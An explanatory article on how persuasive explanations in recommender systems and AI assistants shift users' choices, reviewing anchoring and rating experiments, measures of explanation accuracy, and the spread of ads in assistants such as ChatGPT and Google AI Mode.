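# How persuasive explanations in recommender systems shift users' choices, and how to judge whether that is manipulation

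## What recommender explanations are and what they are meant to do

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person, usually based on the person's past behavior or a request they typed. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films, and brokers to suggest investments. Many recommenders show an explanation next to the suggested item, which is a text or graphic that gives reasons to accept or reject it. An explanation can be four words ("Because you watched *Tootsie*"), a bar chart of other customers' ratings, or, in an assistant such as ChatGPT, several paragraphs of advice.

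Researchers began studying explanations around 2000, largely because recommenders did not show users how they worked. They soon found that explanations also change what people choose. Someone who reads a good reason to watch a film becomes more likely to watch it, whether or not they will enjoy it. A company can use this effect to steer users, that is, to push their choices toward the items it favours. Steering may be harmless. It counts as manipulation when it is wrongful by some stated criterion, and the criteria differ.

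### From ratings to a ranked list

The classic method is collaborative filtering: the software predicts what one person will like from what other people liked. The oldest version is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose Maya rates films from 1 to 5 stars, her average is 3.5, and she has never seen *Groundhog Day*. The system looks for users whose past ratings rise and fall with hers and gives each of these neighbours a similarity score. For each neighbour it notes how far their rating of *Groundhog Day* lies above or below their own average. Then it computes:

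predicted rating = Maya's average + (sum of similarity × deviation) ÷ (sum of similarities)

If three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and deviations of +1, +1.5 and −0.4, the fraction is 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 0.8, and the prediction is 4.3 stars. The system repeats this for every film Maya has not seen, sorts the films by predicted rating and shows her the top of the list.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes most later systems as learning a "latent representation" of each user and each item from past interactions. Each representation is a list of numbers, and a common way to score an item for a user is to multiply their two lists entry by entry and add up the products. One of the numbers may happen to track something like dry humour, but nobody has labelled any of them, so the operator often has no plain-language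 reason to give for a recommendation. If a person with no history types a request, the software has to match the words of the request against descriptions of the items.

In all these designs, the explanation comes after the ranking, and the operator can attach any text or none. This lets experimenters show the same film at the same rank with two different texts and attribute the difference in choices to the text. It also means that nothing in the system forces the text to match the reason the film ranked first.

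### Describing the choice, or justifying it afterwards

Here is the same recommendation in four styles, with the condition under which each would be a true account of how the system chose.

| Style | Text beside *Groundhog Day* | Describes the choice if |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | "33 of the 40 people closest to you in taste gave this 4 or 5 stars." | the score came from those 40 people's ratings |
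| Item features | "A comedy with Bill Murray." | the system scores films by genre and cast |
| Past likes | "Because you liked *Tootsie*." | the film would drop in the ranking without Maya's *Tootsie* rating |
| Written prose | "You seem to like comedies that turn darker than they look. This one starts as a joke about a bad day and ends somewhere else." | the system really used that trait of hers, which she cannot tell from the text |

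If the neighbour method chose the film, the line about similar users describes how. The line about *Tootsie* might too, since that rating helped determine who Maya's neighbours are. The line about Bill Murray is a justification. It is true of the film and may be useful to Maya, but it played no part in the calculation. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, computer scientists at the University of Aberdeen, make the same distinction in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. They count Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" as transparent because it exposes the data behind the suggestion, but not "It is a funny comedy" when the suggestion came from collaborative filtering.

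They do not see this as a flaw, because to explain can also mean to describe something in detail, and a description serves its purpose if it lets a person judge whether a film suits them. This seems right but incomplete. The writer of a justification can choose what to include, which an honest trace of the calculation does not allow. No text has room for every feature of an item, so a person or program has to select some, and can mention Bill Murray while leaving out that the hero relives the same day for most of the film. The reader may then get the wrong idea even if every word is true.

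### Seven aims, and two that pull apart

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven things that an explanation can be for:

- Transparency: show how the system arrives at its suggestions.
- Scrutability: give users a way to correct the system when it has them wrong.
- Trust: make people more confident in the system.
- Effectiveness: lead people to good decisions, such as buying a book they will enjoy.
- Persuasiveness: get people to try or buy the item.
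- Efficiency: shorten the time that a decision takes.
- Satisfaction: make the system easier or more pleasant to use.

Some of these aims support each other, since people may come to trust a system whose explanations help them decide well. Others conflict. For example, transparency can lower trust if users see how the system works and are not impressed. Designers therefore have to choose their main aims before they build or test anything, and a study's report that an explanation "worked" is informative only if readers know which aim it achieved.

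The most important conflict here is between persuasiveness and effectiveness. Suppose 100 people see a recommendation for a film that 40 of them would enjoy. A glowing text gets 80 people to watch it, 38 who will enjoy it and 42 who will not. Counting the 18 who rightly stay away, 56 people make a good decision. A candid text ("dry, repetitive by design, slow to warm up") gets only 45 to watch, 34 who will enjoy it and 11 who will not. Counting the 49 who rightly stay away, 83 people make a good decision. An operator who counts acceptances will keep the glowing text, even though the audience as a whole does better with the candid one.

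The two can agree. If 95 of the 100 would love the film and most of them underrate it, the glowing text does well on both counts. A large effect on choices is therefore not in itself evidence of harm. To judge harm, one has to know how people would have liked what they chose.

### The first experiment

This literature goes back to *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000) by Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, who worked on MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota. They asked 78 MovieLens users to imagine having a free evening and enough money for one cinema ticket. Each user then saw 21 film recommendations, with the titles hidden and a different style of explanation for each, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see the film.

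A bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, middling and bad scored highest, with a mean of 5.25. Two control versions without supporting data scored about 4.5. Several explanations scored lower than these controls, including the film's overall average rating, at 3.94, so adding an explanation does not always make a recommendation more persuasive. Mentioning the user's favourite actor or actress scored well on average, but responses varied widely. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that this feature matters much more to some people than to others.

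The second-highest-rated explanation, averaging 5.19, was a statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's taste correctly 80% of the time. It contained no information about the film. People became more willing to see an unnamed film because they were told the system had a good record. That is sensible if the record is real, but designers could easily exploit the same response with a false one.

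Hiding the titles prevented participants from using their own knowledge of the films, which would normally protect them from a bad suggestion. Participants only stated their intentions, and each person saw all 21 styles, which invites comparison between them. The main limitation is that nobody went to see the film, so the experiment measured persuasiveness but could not measure effectiveness. Bilgic and Mooney addressed this gap in 2005 by comparing people's ratings of an item before and after they tried it.

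### What language models changed

In 2000 the researchers wrote the 21 styles by hand. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can write explanations and hold a conversation, can produce a new one for every user and every item. Such tailoring is older than LLMs. Tintarev and Masthoff cite a 2001 experiment by Carenini and Moore on houses for sale, in which arguments fitted to the buyer's priorities, such as a good location, made people more likely to adopt a house than untailored arguments did. The study could not test whether the buyers would have liked living there. In their own studies with films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff found, against their expectation, that personalised descriptions were less effective than the alternatives, though they may have pleased users more. Those were simple descriptions of features, and LLM prose might do better, but a text written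 for one person may not inform that person better.

Conversational recommenders, which ask questions, answer them and make suggestions in dialogue, can now also adapt an explanation to a user's objections. If Maya says she finds Bill Murray tiresome, the next message can address that. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, compares the change to the difference between reading a textbook and talking to its author, and concludes that the potential for influence is much greater. The comparison is plausible, but the evidence the essay cites is a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models shifted attitudes and behaviour about as well as humans did. That result does not show whether dialogue is more persuasive than fixed text.

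A less visible change is in which model selects the items. Wang and colleagues divide the new systems into two groups. In "LLM-enhanced" recommenders, a conventional model still ranks the items, and the LLM helps, for instance by turning item descriptions into data or inferring users' tastes from their reviews. In "LLM-based" recommenders, the LLM receives the user's history and the candidate items, often as text, and generates the recommendation itself. Some versions also keep a memory of the user and use outside tools.

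Older designs separated choosing an item from explaining the choice. When one model does both, an instruction to favour some brand can change the item, the reasons and the tone all at once, so an experimenter who compares two such systems can't tell which of these influenced people's choices. The stated reasons are also generated text, so they are not necessarily a true account of the choice, even though the same model produced both. Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* reports that the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy and told them to justify the recommendation transparently. The two gave very different answers without making clear how they had reached them, and in some cases recommended computers that do not exist.

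### Who sells space in assistants

Advertising has reached most of the large assistants. According to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft followed with Copilot. By January 2026, ads were also appearing in Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and in Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, and OpenAI had just announced a test of ads.

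That test grew quickly. OpenAI launched its ad platform in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, on a service with over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company's announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free and low-cost tiers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the audience of those tiers. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the ad business at $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is extrapolated from the days after the Cyber Monday sales; before the holiday season the rate was $2 billion.

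Most of this is not yet an explanation in the sense used here. OpenAI has promised to label ads, keep them separate from the answer and not let them affect it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the company's account, in which one language model reads the conversation and proposes ads while a separate system writes the reply. Francesco Salvi, who worked on a Princeton study of chatbots instructed to sell, told Swissinfo that the promise is hard to trust as long as outside auditors cannot inspect the model. His concern is reasonable, but the lack of outside checks does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise, and none of these reports documents an assistant whose operator secretly tells it to argue for a sponsor. The experiments that give chatbots such instructions test what could happen.

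Some formats come closer. OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The persuasive text is then the product itself, and it can respond to objections. Google has tested ads that look like ordinary AI Mode prose with ordinary links, under the label "Sponsored" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). In late October it extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, and promised clear labels (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). An observer soon found ads as deep as the fourth follow-up (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). For Gemini, Google's separate assistant, there is a reported plan to use what people say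 in conversation to detect that they might want to buy something (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

### What an assessor has to find out

Suppose someone at a regulator or one of these companies suspects that an assistant's text pushes people toward a sponsored pair of headphones. To check, they need to know what those people wanted before they read the text. Nobody can directly observe what a person would have chosen without the text, so every study uses a benchmark preference as a stand-in, such as an earlier rating or the choices of a similar group who did not see the text.

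If 60 of 100 people choose the headphones with the text and 45 of 100 do in the comparison group, the shift is 15 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the text might have won over 20 people and put off 5. The shift also depends on what the comparison group saw, which might be a neutral text, no text or a different ranking.

The assessor has to ask separately whether the influence harmed anyone, since the sponsored headphones may be better than what people had in mind. The assessor also has to ask whether buyers noticed it, because a buyer who recognizes the sales pitch can discount it, while one who takes it for neutral advice has no reason to. Measurements alone will not settle whether the influence was wrong, because people who agree on every number can disagree about whether a truthful, one-sided text that leaves its reader no worse off is manipulation.

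## How to establish what the user preferred beforehand

Five kinds of evidence can serve as the benchmark preference, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Benchmark preference | What the assessor does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choice or rating | Asks people what they want before they see the explanation | They had a view, reported it accurately and would have kept it |
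| Predicted ranking | Estimates from past ratings which items each person likes most | The past ratings reflect the person's taste, and the prediction is accurate |
| Rating after experience | Asks people how they liked the item once they have tried it | The explanation did not affect the experience or the rating |
| Better on any preferences | Checks whether people took an option that is worse for everyone | The assessor has counted everything a buyer could care about |
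| Endorsement after disclosure | Tells people about the influence and asks whether they stand by the choice | People can judge the choice afresh, without annoyance or pride |

### Where each benchmark misleads

Asking beforehand is the most direct method, and the film site MovieLens did it for over a year. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, describe a row on the homepage that showed each user eight films. Users could enter the rating they expected to give a film they had not seen, from 0.5 to 5 stars, and how sure they were. The researchers assume that people choose the film they expect to enjoy most, so a recommendation can change their choice by changing what they expect. A recommendation is useful to users only if it sometimes changes their choices, so a shift away from an earlier rating is not suspicious in itself.

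Suppose Maya expects to give *Groundhog Day* 2 stars because she thinks it is a nature documentary. The explanation mentions that it is a comedy, and she now expects to give it 4. Her expected rating has changed a lot, but only because the explanation corrected her mistake about what kind of film it was.

Asking users for ratings beforehand also has practical problems. People choose whether to answer, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Aridor and colleagues started with a pool of about 10,000 films and cut it to about 1,100 once they saw how often users responded. The site also kept showing its usual recommendations in the row above, so users gave some of these "earlier" ratings after seeing other recommendations. Ratings also change when nobody is trying to change them. Sami's University of Michigan lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009) reports that MovieLens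 users who rated films a second time were consistent about 60% of the time. An assessor who compared each person's two ratings would therefore find that roughly 40 in 100 had "shifted" without any influence.

An assessor can predict a user's ranking instead of asking for it, but the predictions are rough. In experiments on songs, researchers compared six prediction methods. The best one was off by an average of 0.78 stars on a five-star scale, with large errors given extra weight. Guessing each person's own average rating for every song was off by 0.85. If the best method predicts 3.9 stars for one song and 3.6 for another, the person actually prefers the second about four times in ten, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. An assessor who treats choosing the second song as a sign of steering will therefore often be wrong.

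Ratings given after watching a film are better informed than ratings based on a blurb. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, point out that participants in recommender studies usually can't try the items, and that judging them anyway may be error-prone. But Maya can only rate the film she watched, not the one she would have picked instead, which she might have liked more. The explanation she read may also have affected her rating, and the experiments below test for a very similar effect.

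The fourth benchmark requires no knowledge of the person's tastes. If one option is worse than another whatever the buyer wants, choosing it is a mistake. Researchers often use investment funds for this, because two funds can hold the same assets and charge different fees. Most products are harder to rank this way. Suppose one camera has 8 megapixels and a 3x zoom, and another has 6 megapixels and a 2x zoom. The second looks worse, but a buyer who wants a camera that fits in a pocket might still prefer it if it is smaller.

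This benchmark can also miss steering. A shop might list C only because it makes A look good by comparison. If this works, buyers switch from B to A and nobody buys C, so an assessor who searches for dominated purchases finds none.

An assessor can instead tell buyers how they were influenced and ask directly whether they endorse that influence. Some philosophers also use this endorsement to test whether an influence is wrong. However, it can be misleading evidence of what the buyer wanted. Someone who learns that a company paid for the recommendation may reject headphones they love because they resent the method, and someone else may defend a poor purchase because admitting the mistake is embarrassing.

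### When there was nothing fixed to move

People often construct their preferences while choosing, using whatever is in front of them, such as the other options on the page or a number beside the picture. This is the hardest objection to any attempt to establish what they preferred beforehand. The editors' preface to *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011) states that users "do not know their preferences beforehand."

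In an experiment in the same volume, Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig asked students at the University of Klagenfurt how they would invest €5,000, and collected 535 valid sessions. One group chose between public bonds, gold and mixed funds. Another group could also choose shares, which offered a higher return at a much higher risk. More people chose mixed funds when shares were on the list, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). If people had arrived with a fixed ranking, adding shares could have drawn some of them away from mixed funds, but not towards them. Teppan and Felfernig suggest that people like middling options, and that adding shares put mixed funds nearer the middle. Adding a savings book at the safe end seemed to do the same for bonds, though that evidence was weaker (p = 0.079).

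If a customer has no settled view about headphones, an operator accused of steering them can argue that there was no view to change and that the explanation only helped the customer form one. Assessing this defence requires knowing how easily a recommender can influence a preference as it forms, and how much of the preference already existed.

### Films and false predictions

In an early study on MovieLens, *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users to re-rate films. Beside some films, the site showed a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set one point above or below the user's earlier rating. Their new ratings tended to move toward the false prediction. Some users changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a US National Science Foundation release about the study published by Innovations Report.

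In a second experiment, users rated films they had not rated before. Some saw accurate predictions, and others saw predictions the researchers had skewed up or down. Users' ratings again leaned toward the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Users were less satisfied with the false predictions, so they were at least partly aware of the influence.

This is good evidence that a displayed number changes what people report, but weaker evidence that it changes their preferences. Someone who saw a film three years ago may not remember how much they liked it, and may reasonably use the prediction as a reminder. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues made this criticism in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), and designed experiments to address it by asking people for a rating right after they watched something new, when they had little need to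 rely on memory. They published the work in full in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, but the numbers here are from the 2011 version.

In their first study, 206 people watched and rated the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to see a supposed personal prediction of either 4.5 or 1.5 stars before giving their rating. Some saw it before the episode and others after. The researchers told some of those who saw it before the episode that the system was an early test version and could only make a tentative guess. A control group of 29 saw no prediction and rated the episode 3.22 on average.

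| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a "tentative" system | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.70 stars is 0.71 standard deviations of individual ratings, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions.

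These numbers are informative because the predictions were assigned at random. Suppose MovieLens's ordinary records showed that people who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars went on to give 4.4, while people who saw 2 stars gave 2.3. The predictions might have influenced them, but the system might equally have been accurate and shown high predictions to people who were going to like the film anyway. Here, chance decided who saw 4.5 and who saw 1.5, so the two groups should have liked the episode equally on average, and the prediction is the likely cause of the gap between their ratings. The researchers did not need to know what any of these people really thought of the episode.

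### Anchoring or learning

Adomavicius and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their judgments toward it. On the classic account, people start from the number and don't adjust far enough away from it. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates leaned toward the number the wheel had landed on.

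A predicted rating is different, because it is supposed to carry information. If people who share Maya's taste loved a film, she has a reason to expect to like it. Both processes fit the same simple formula:

rating given = own judgment + w × (number shown − own judgment)

If Maya would have given 3 stars, sees a rating of 4.5 and answers 3.3, then w, the share of the gap she moved toward the displayed rating, is 0.2. Someone who is learning from the displayed rating should give it more weight when its source is reliable and less when they already know a lot. With pure anchoring, the source should make no difference.

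In the comedy study, the two predictions were 3 stars apart, so dividing each gap by 3 gives an estimate of w. It was 0.23 for people who saw the prediction before the episode, 0.18 for those who saw it afterwards and 0.08 for those who read that the system was tentative. The drop from 0.23 to 0.08 could easily be chance. It means the gap shrank by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The drop looks like learning, or at least trust, but it is weak support for the authors' conclusion that the effect is not purely numerical.

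The timing result is harder to explain as learning. People who saw the predicted rating only after watching the comedy shifted their own ratings almost as much as those who saw it beforehand, though they hardly needed a prediction by then to know how funny they had found the episode. They may have been unsure how to turn their reaction into stars, and used the prediction to decide whether "quite funny" meant 3 or 4. In that case, it changed the rating they gave more than how much they liked the episode. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, since the rating is its only measure of liking.

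A second study used a working recommender, which picked a show for each of 197 new participants and predicted their rating. Each participant saw the real prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Compared with people who saw the real prediction, those who saw the raised one rated the show 0.40 stars higher on average, and those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 lower. The 0.52-star gap between the raised and lowered groups is 0.53 standard deviations and implies a w of about 0.17. People who saw the real prediction rated their show 0.13 stars above it, and people who saw no prediction rated theirs 0.14 above what the recommender had predicted. So showing an accurate prediction made no visible difference on average, and the shift came from altering it.

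In the third study, 61 people rated jokes. Each rated 50 so the recommender could make predictions, then 40 more with a prediction beside each one. The researchers left ten of those predictions unchanged and moved the other thirty up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Each star of alteration moved the rating by 0.35 stars on average, with no threshold below which the effect vanished. A company could therefore alter its predictions by only half a star and still expect to steer users' ratings somewhat.

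All of these experiments changed a number. Wording is a separate matter, which Balog and colleagues set out to isolate.

### What people would pay

Giving a rating costs nothing, so if people only adjust the stars they report, the practical harm may be small. The same group therefore measured what people would pay for digital songs in three experiments, reported in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018). Participants first rated at least 50 songs so that a recommender could predict how much they would like others. They then named the price they would pay for songs they did not own, each shown with a star rating.

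In the first experiment, the displayed stars were random. In the second, they were real predictions that the researchers had altered. In the third, people had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before pricing it, which should have reduced their uncertainty. The displayed rating affected prices in all three. *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), a summary from the Carlson School of Management at the group's university, reports that each extra star raised prices by 10 to 15%.

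In the appendix to the 2018 paper, the researchers estimated how much the price changed with each extra star displayed and, separately, with each extra star the recommender actually predicted. The second figure is a rough measure of existing taste. A displayed star added 56% as much to the price as a predicted star in the first experiment, and 26% as much in the second. The figure for the third experiment was 24%, but it is not strictly comparable because the researchers estimated it with a model that also allowed for the order of the songs. They found no clear sign that the effect faded as people worked through the list.

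These results are evidence against the extreme form of the objection, which holds that people have no preference before they choose. People's earlier ratings of other songs predicted what they would pay for new ones better than the number on the screen did. But the results don't rule out a milder form of the objection. People seem to arrive with a rough idea of how much they like something and work out the rest on the spot, and the displayed number can influence that second step even after they have heard the music.

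### What a comparison group can show

The best reply to the objection is that an assessor can measure influence without finding a fixed preference. Even if everyone in both groups of the earlier headphones example had no view beforehand and decided on the spot, the shift of 15 percentage points would still mean that the text changed what people bought.

This answers the operator who says the text only helped customers form a preference. Perhaps it did, but they would have formed a different one without it, and the operator chose which text they saw. The reply applies whether the text worked through anchoring or learning.

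A comparison group does not supply a neutral starting point, because its members also formed their preferences from what they saw, such as the order of the list or the wording of a different text. In the comedy study, viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22, but an assessor can't safely treat that as what the episode was really worth to them. An assessor therefore has to defend the choice of comparison. For a sponsored text, a sensible comparison is the text the same assistant would have written without a sponsor.

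The comparison also does not identify which users were moved, because it measures only the net shift. The experiment alone shows only that, of the 60 in 100 who bought the headphones, between 15 and 55 would not have done so without the text. The number is 15 if the text put nobody off, and 55 if it put off 40 people who would otherwise have bought them.

Repeated choices by the same person help a little. Each participant in the joke study saw many altered predictions, so Adomavicius and colleagues could calculate how closely each person's ratings followed the alterations. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 and averaged 0.37. Each correlation comes from a few dozen jokes at most, so some of this spread is noise, but it looks too wide to be noise alone. Some people apparently followed the alterations closely, while others ignored them or moved their ratings in the opposite direction.

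This makes the influence hard to undo afterwards. One approach in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* is to adjust biased ratings by calculation. A simple version would use the average effect, 0.35 stars per star of error in the prediction, and subtract about half a star from any rating given beside a prediction that was 1.5 stars too high. This would be right on average, but it would introduce an error into the rating of a person who had ignored the prediction, and the recommender would then use that rating to choose what to suggest next.

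An assessor handling one customer's complaint needs evidence about that customer as well as group averages. If the customer asked the assistant for light headphones under €100 and bought heavy ones at €180, her request is a better guide to what she wanted than any group average. Even then, she may have learned something before buying that gave her a good reason to change her mind.

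## How to tell whether an explanation informs or only sells

A comparison group can show that a text changed which headphones people bought, but not whether the text helped them judge the headphones. To find that out, an assessor has to compare what people expected after reading the text with what they thought once they knew the product. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney introduced a simple way to do this in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), and later researchers have often reused it.

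### Rating a book twice

Bilgic and Mooney tested LIBRA, a book recommender. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The participant reads an explanation for a recommended book and rates the book from the explanation alone.
2. The participant gets to know the book.
3. The participant rates the book again.

If the explanation informed the participant well, the two ratings should be close. If the first is much higher, the explanation oversold the book.

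The study compared three styles of explanation. One was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the book, much like the chart that did best with MovieLens users in 2000. Another listed words from the book's description that matched books the participant had liked. The third listed the participant's past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation.

The study covered 34 participants and 53 recommendations. With the bar chart, first ratings averaged about three-quarters of a point too high on a five-point scale and had almost no correlation with the second ratings. The other two styles had an average error of about zero. For the keyword list, the correlation between first and second ratings was modest, at about a third. For the list of past ratings, it was weaker and not statistically significant.

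So the explanation style that had made people most eager to see a film was the worst at helping them predict what they would think of a book. This is probably because most ratings on such sites are high, so nearly every book's chart looks good. The sample was small, though, and in step 2 participants looked at the book's Amazon page rather than reading the book.

### Average error and correlation

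Bilgic and Mooney needed two measures because neither is enough alone. The mean signed difference is the average of the first rating minus the second, so it is positive if the explanations oversell and negative if they undersell. The correlation between the two ratings runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the first ratings separate the books people go on to like from the ones they don't.

Here are three invented texts, each covering three books.

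| Text | Ratings from the text | Ratings after reading the books | Mean signed difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 0 | None, since the first ratings never vary |
| Gushing | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Sponsored | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | +0.67 | 0 |

The bland text has no average error, but it doesn't help a reader choose between the books. The gushing text oversells every book by one point, so a reader who wants just one book will still pick the right one. It is more harmful to someone deciding whether to buy at all, who may pay for a 3 thinking it is a 4.

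The sponsored text is accurate about two books and adds two points to the third. Its average error is smaller than the gushing text's, but the worst book now ties with the best. An assessor who suspects steering should therefore calculate the error separately for sponsored and unsponsored items, because an average over the catalogue can hide a large error on a few products.

At least one later study, *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), uses the average signed difference to measure both effectiveness and persuasiveness. Its averages for different explanation types, based on 147 responses, range from −0.18 to 0.30. One type scored −0.01, which could mean that people judged the items accurately or that large errors cancelled out.

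Tintarev and Masthoff ignore the sign of each error before averaging, so that positive and negative errors don't cancel. This helps, but the bland text is still a problem, because its average absolute error is lower than the gushing text's (0.67 against 1). They had this problem in their own experiments.

### When the product page is also selling

*The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) tested whether explanations helped people judge films accurately. In the first of four experiments, 46 people each rated up to ten films from 1 to 7, once after reading an explanation and again after reading Amazon reviews, which stood in for watching the film. Some explanations said only whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 100. Others gave its genre and either a randomly chosen feature or the feature the person had said mattered most to them.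 The correlations between first and second ratings were 0.43, 0.65 and 0.58 respectively, so all three kinds of explanation seem to have been somewhat informative. But participants also saw the title and cover, which may have told them as much as the text did.

The camera experiment, with 47 people, is more revealing. When the text gave every participant the same three facts (price, brand and type of camera), the average absolute error was 1.14 points. When it gave the three features that each participant cared about most, the error was 1.88. Yet people liked the personalised text better, and after reading it they said they had no opinion of the camera only 1.6% of the time, against 16.7% for the standard text. Personalisation apparently made people more willing to judge the cameras but less accurate. The size of the gap in accuracy is uncertain, because the people who declined to answer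 might have guessed badly, which would make the standard text look better than it was.

Using Amazon reviews as a stand-in is a bigger problem. Participants rated the cameras 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on average after reading the reviews, which suggests that all the explanations undersold them. But 88% of the customer ratings for those cameras were 4 or 5 stars. If a product page oversells a product, an explanation that oversells it equally will show no error, so this method can hide the overselling that an assessor is looking for.

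A bar chart of customer ratings did not oversell the cameras the way it had oversold books, though Tintarev and Masthoff expected it to. This may be because their chart covered all reviewers and not only people with similar tastes. Some participants were also suspicious of charts with no bad ratings, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good".

In the fourth experiment, 48 people watched up to three short films each. The text with the smallest absolute error said only whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films. Its error was 1.09, against 1.69 and 1.78 for the texts that described the film. But people who read it gave no rating 29% of the time, and many others chose the middle of the scale, which limits the error because a guess of 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a guess of 7 can be wrong by 6. Like the bland text, it scored well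 because it left people with no strong opinion. Before trusting a small error, an assessor should therefore check the spread of the first ratings and how many people gave none.

The direction of the error also affects how much harm it does. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered an overestimate less helpful than an underestimate of the same size, particularly for expensive products. This makes sense because someone misled into buying a bad camera has lost the money, but someone put off a good one can still buy another.

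### Friends' names and unfamiliar music

With music, it is easier to have people try the item itself instead of reading a product page, because they can hear three songs in under ten minutes. For *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) recruited 237 people, mostly students, and showed them musicians they didn't know but their Facebook friends had "liked". Each artist's name and picture appeared with one line about who else liked the artist. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out. At least three days later, 175 of them listened to songs by a random selection of those artists, without seeing the line again, and rated how much they liked them.

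| Line beside the artist | Likelihood of checking the artist out | Liking after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Naming a close friend and giving the number of friends made people significantly more interested than naming a random friend or giving the number alone. The effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. After people had listened, their ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups of artists. The correlation between people's interest beforehand and how much they liked the music was only 0.17, so interest accounted for about 3% of the variation in liking.

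Subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake because the two questions differ, and people can enjoy a song by an artist they had no wish to look up. The correlation is more informative, and Sharma and Cosley calculated it after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings than others. They conclude that persuasive explanations may not be informative and "may lead people astray".

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less so. Nobody rated artists without a line about other listeners, so the experiment can't show whether those lines made people's guesses worse. People might have guessed just as badly from only a name and a picture. The comparison between the lines is also imperfect, because the researchers could name a close friend only for artists whom a close friend had liked.

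Still, the design has two features worth copying. One is the delay between the two ratings, which averaged about five days. People who rate a film from an explanation and again within the hour may stick close to their first rating to be consistent, which would make the explanation look more accurate than it was.

The other is that chance decided which artists people heard. On a real shopping site, only buyers find out what a product is like, and people who overestimated it are more likely to buy. Suppose an honest text leaves half its readers expecting slightly too much from a pair of headphones and half expecting slightly too little. If mostly the first half buy them, the buyers will be disappointed on average, even though the text did not oversell them. An assessor using sales data should therefore compare buyers who saw different texts, but even then the texts may have attracted different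 buyers.

### Explanations written by language models

Four recent experiments with LLM-written film explanations ended before anyone watched a film. In the largest, *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) asked 759 Americans which of ten popular films they had seen, then gave them recommendations with no explanation, a generic explanation or one that referred to the films they had seen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations, including the generic one for *Interstellar*, which called it "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness".

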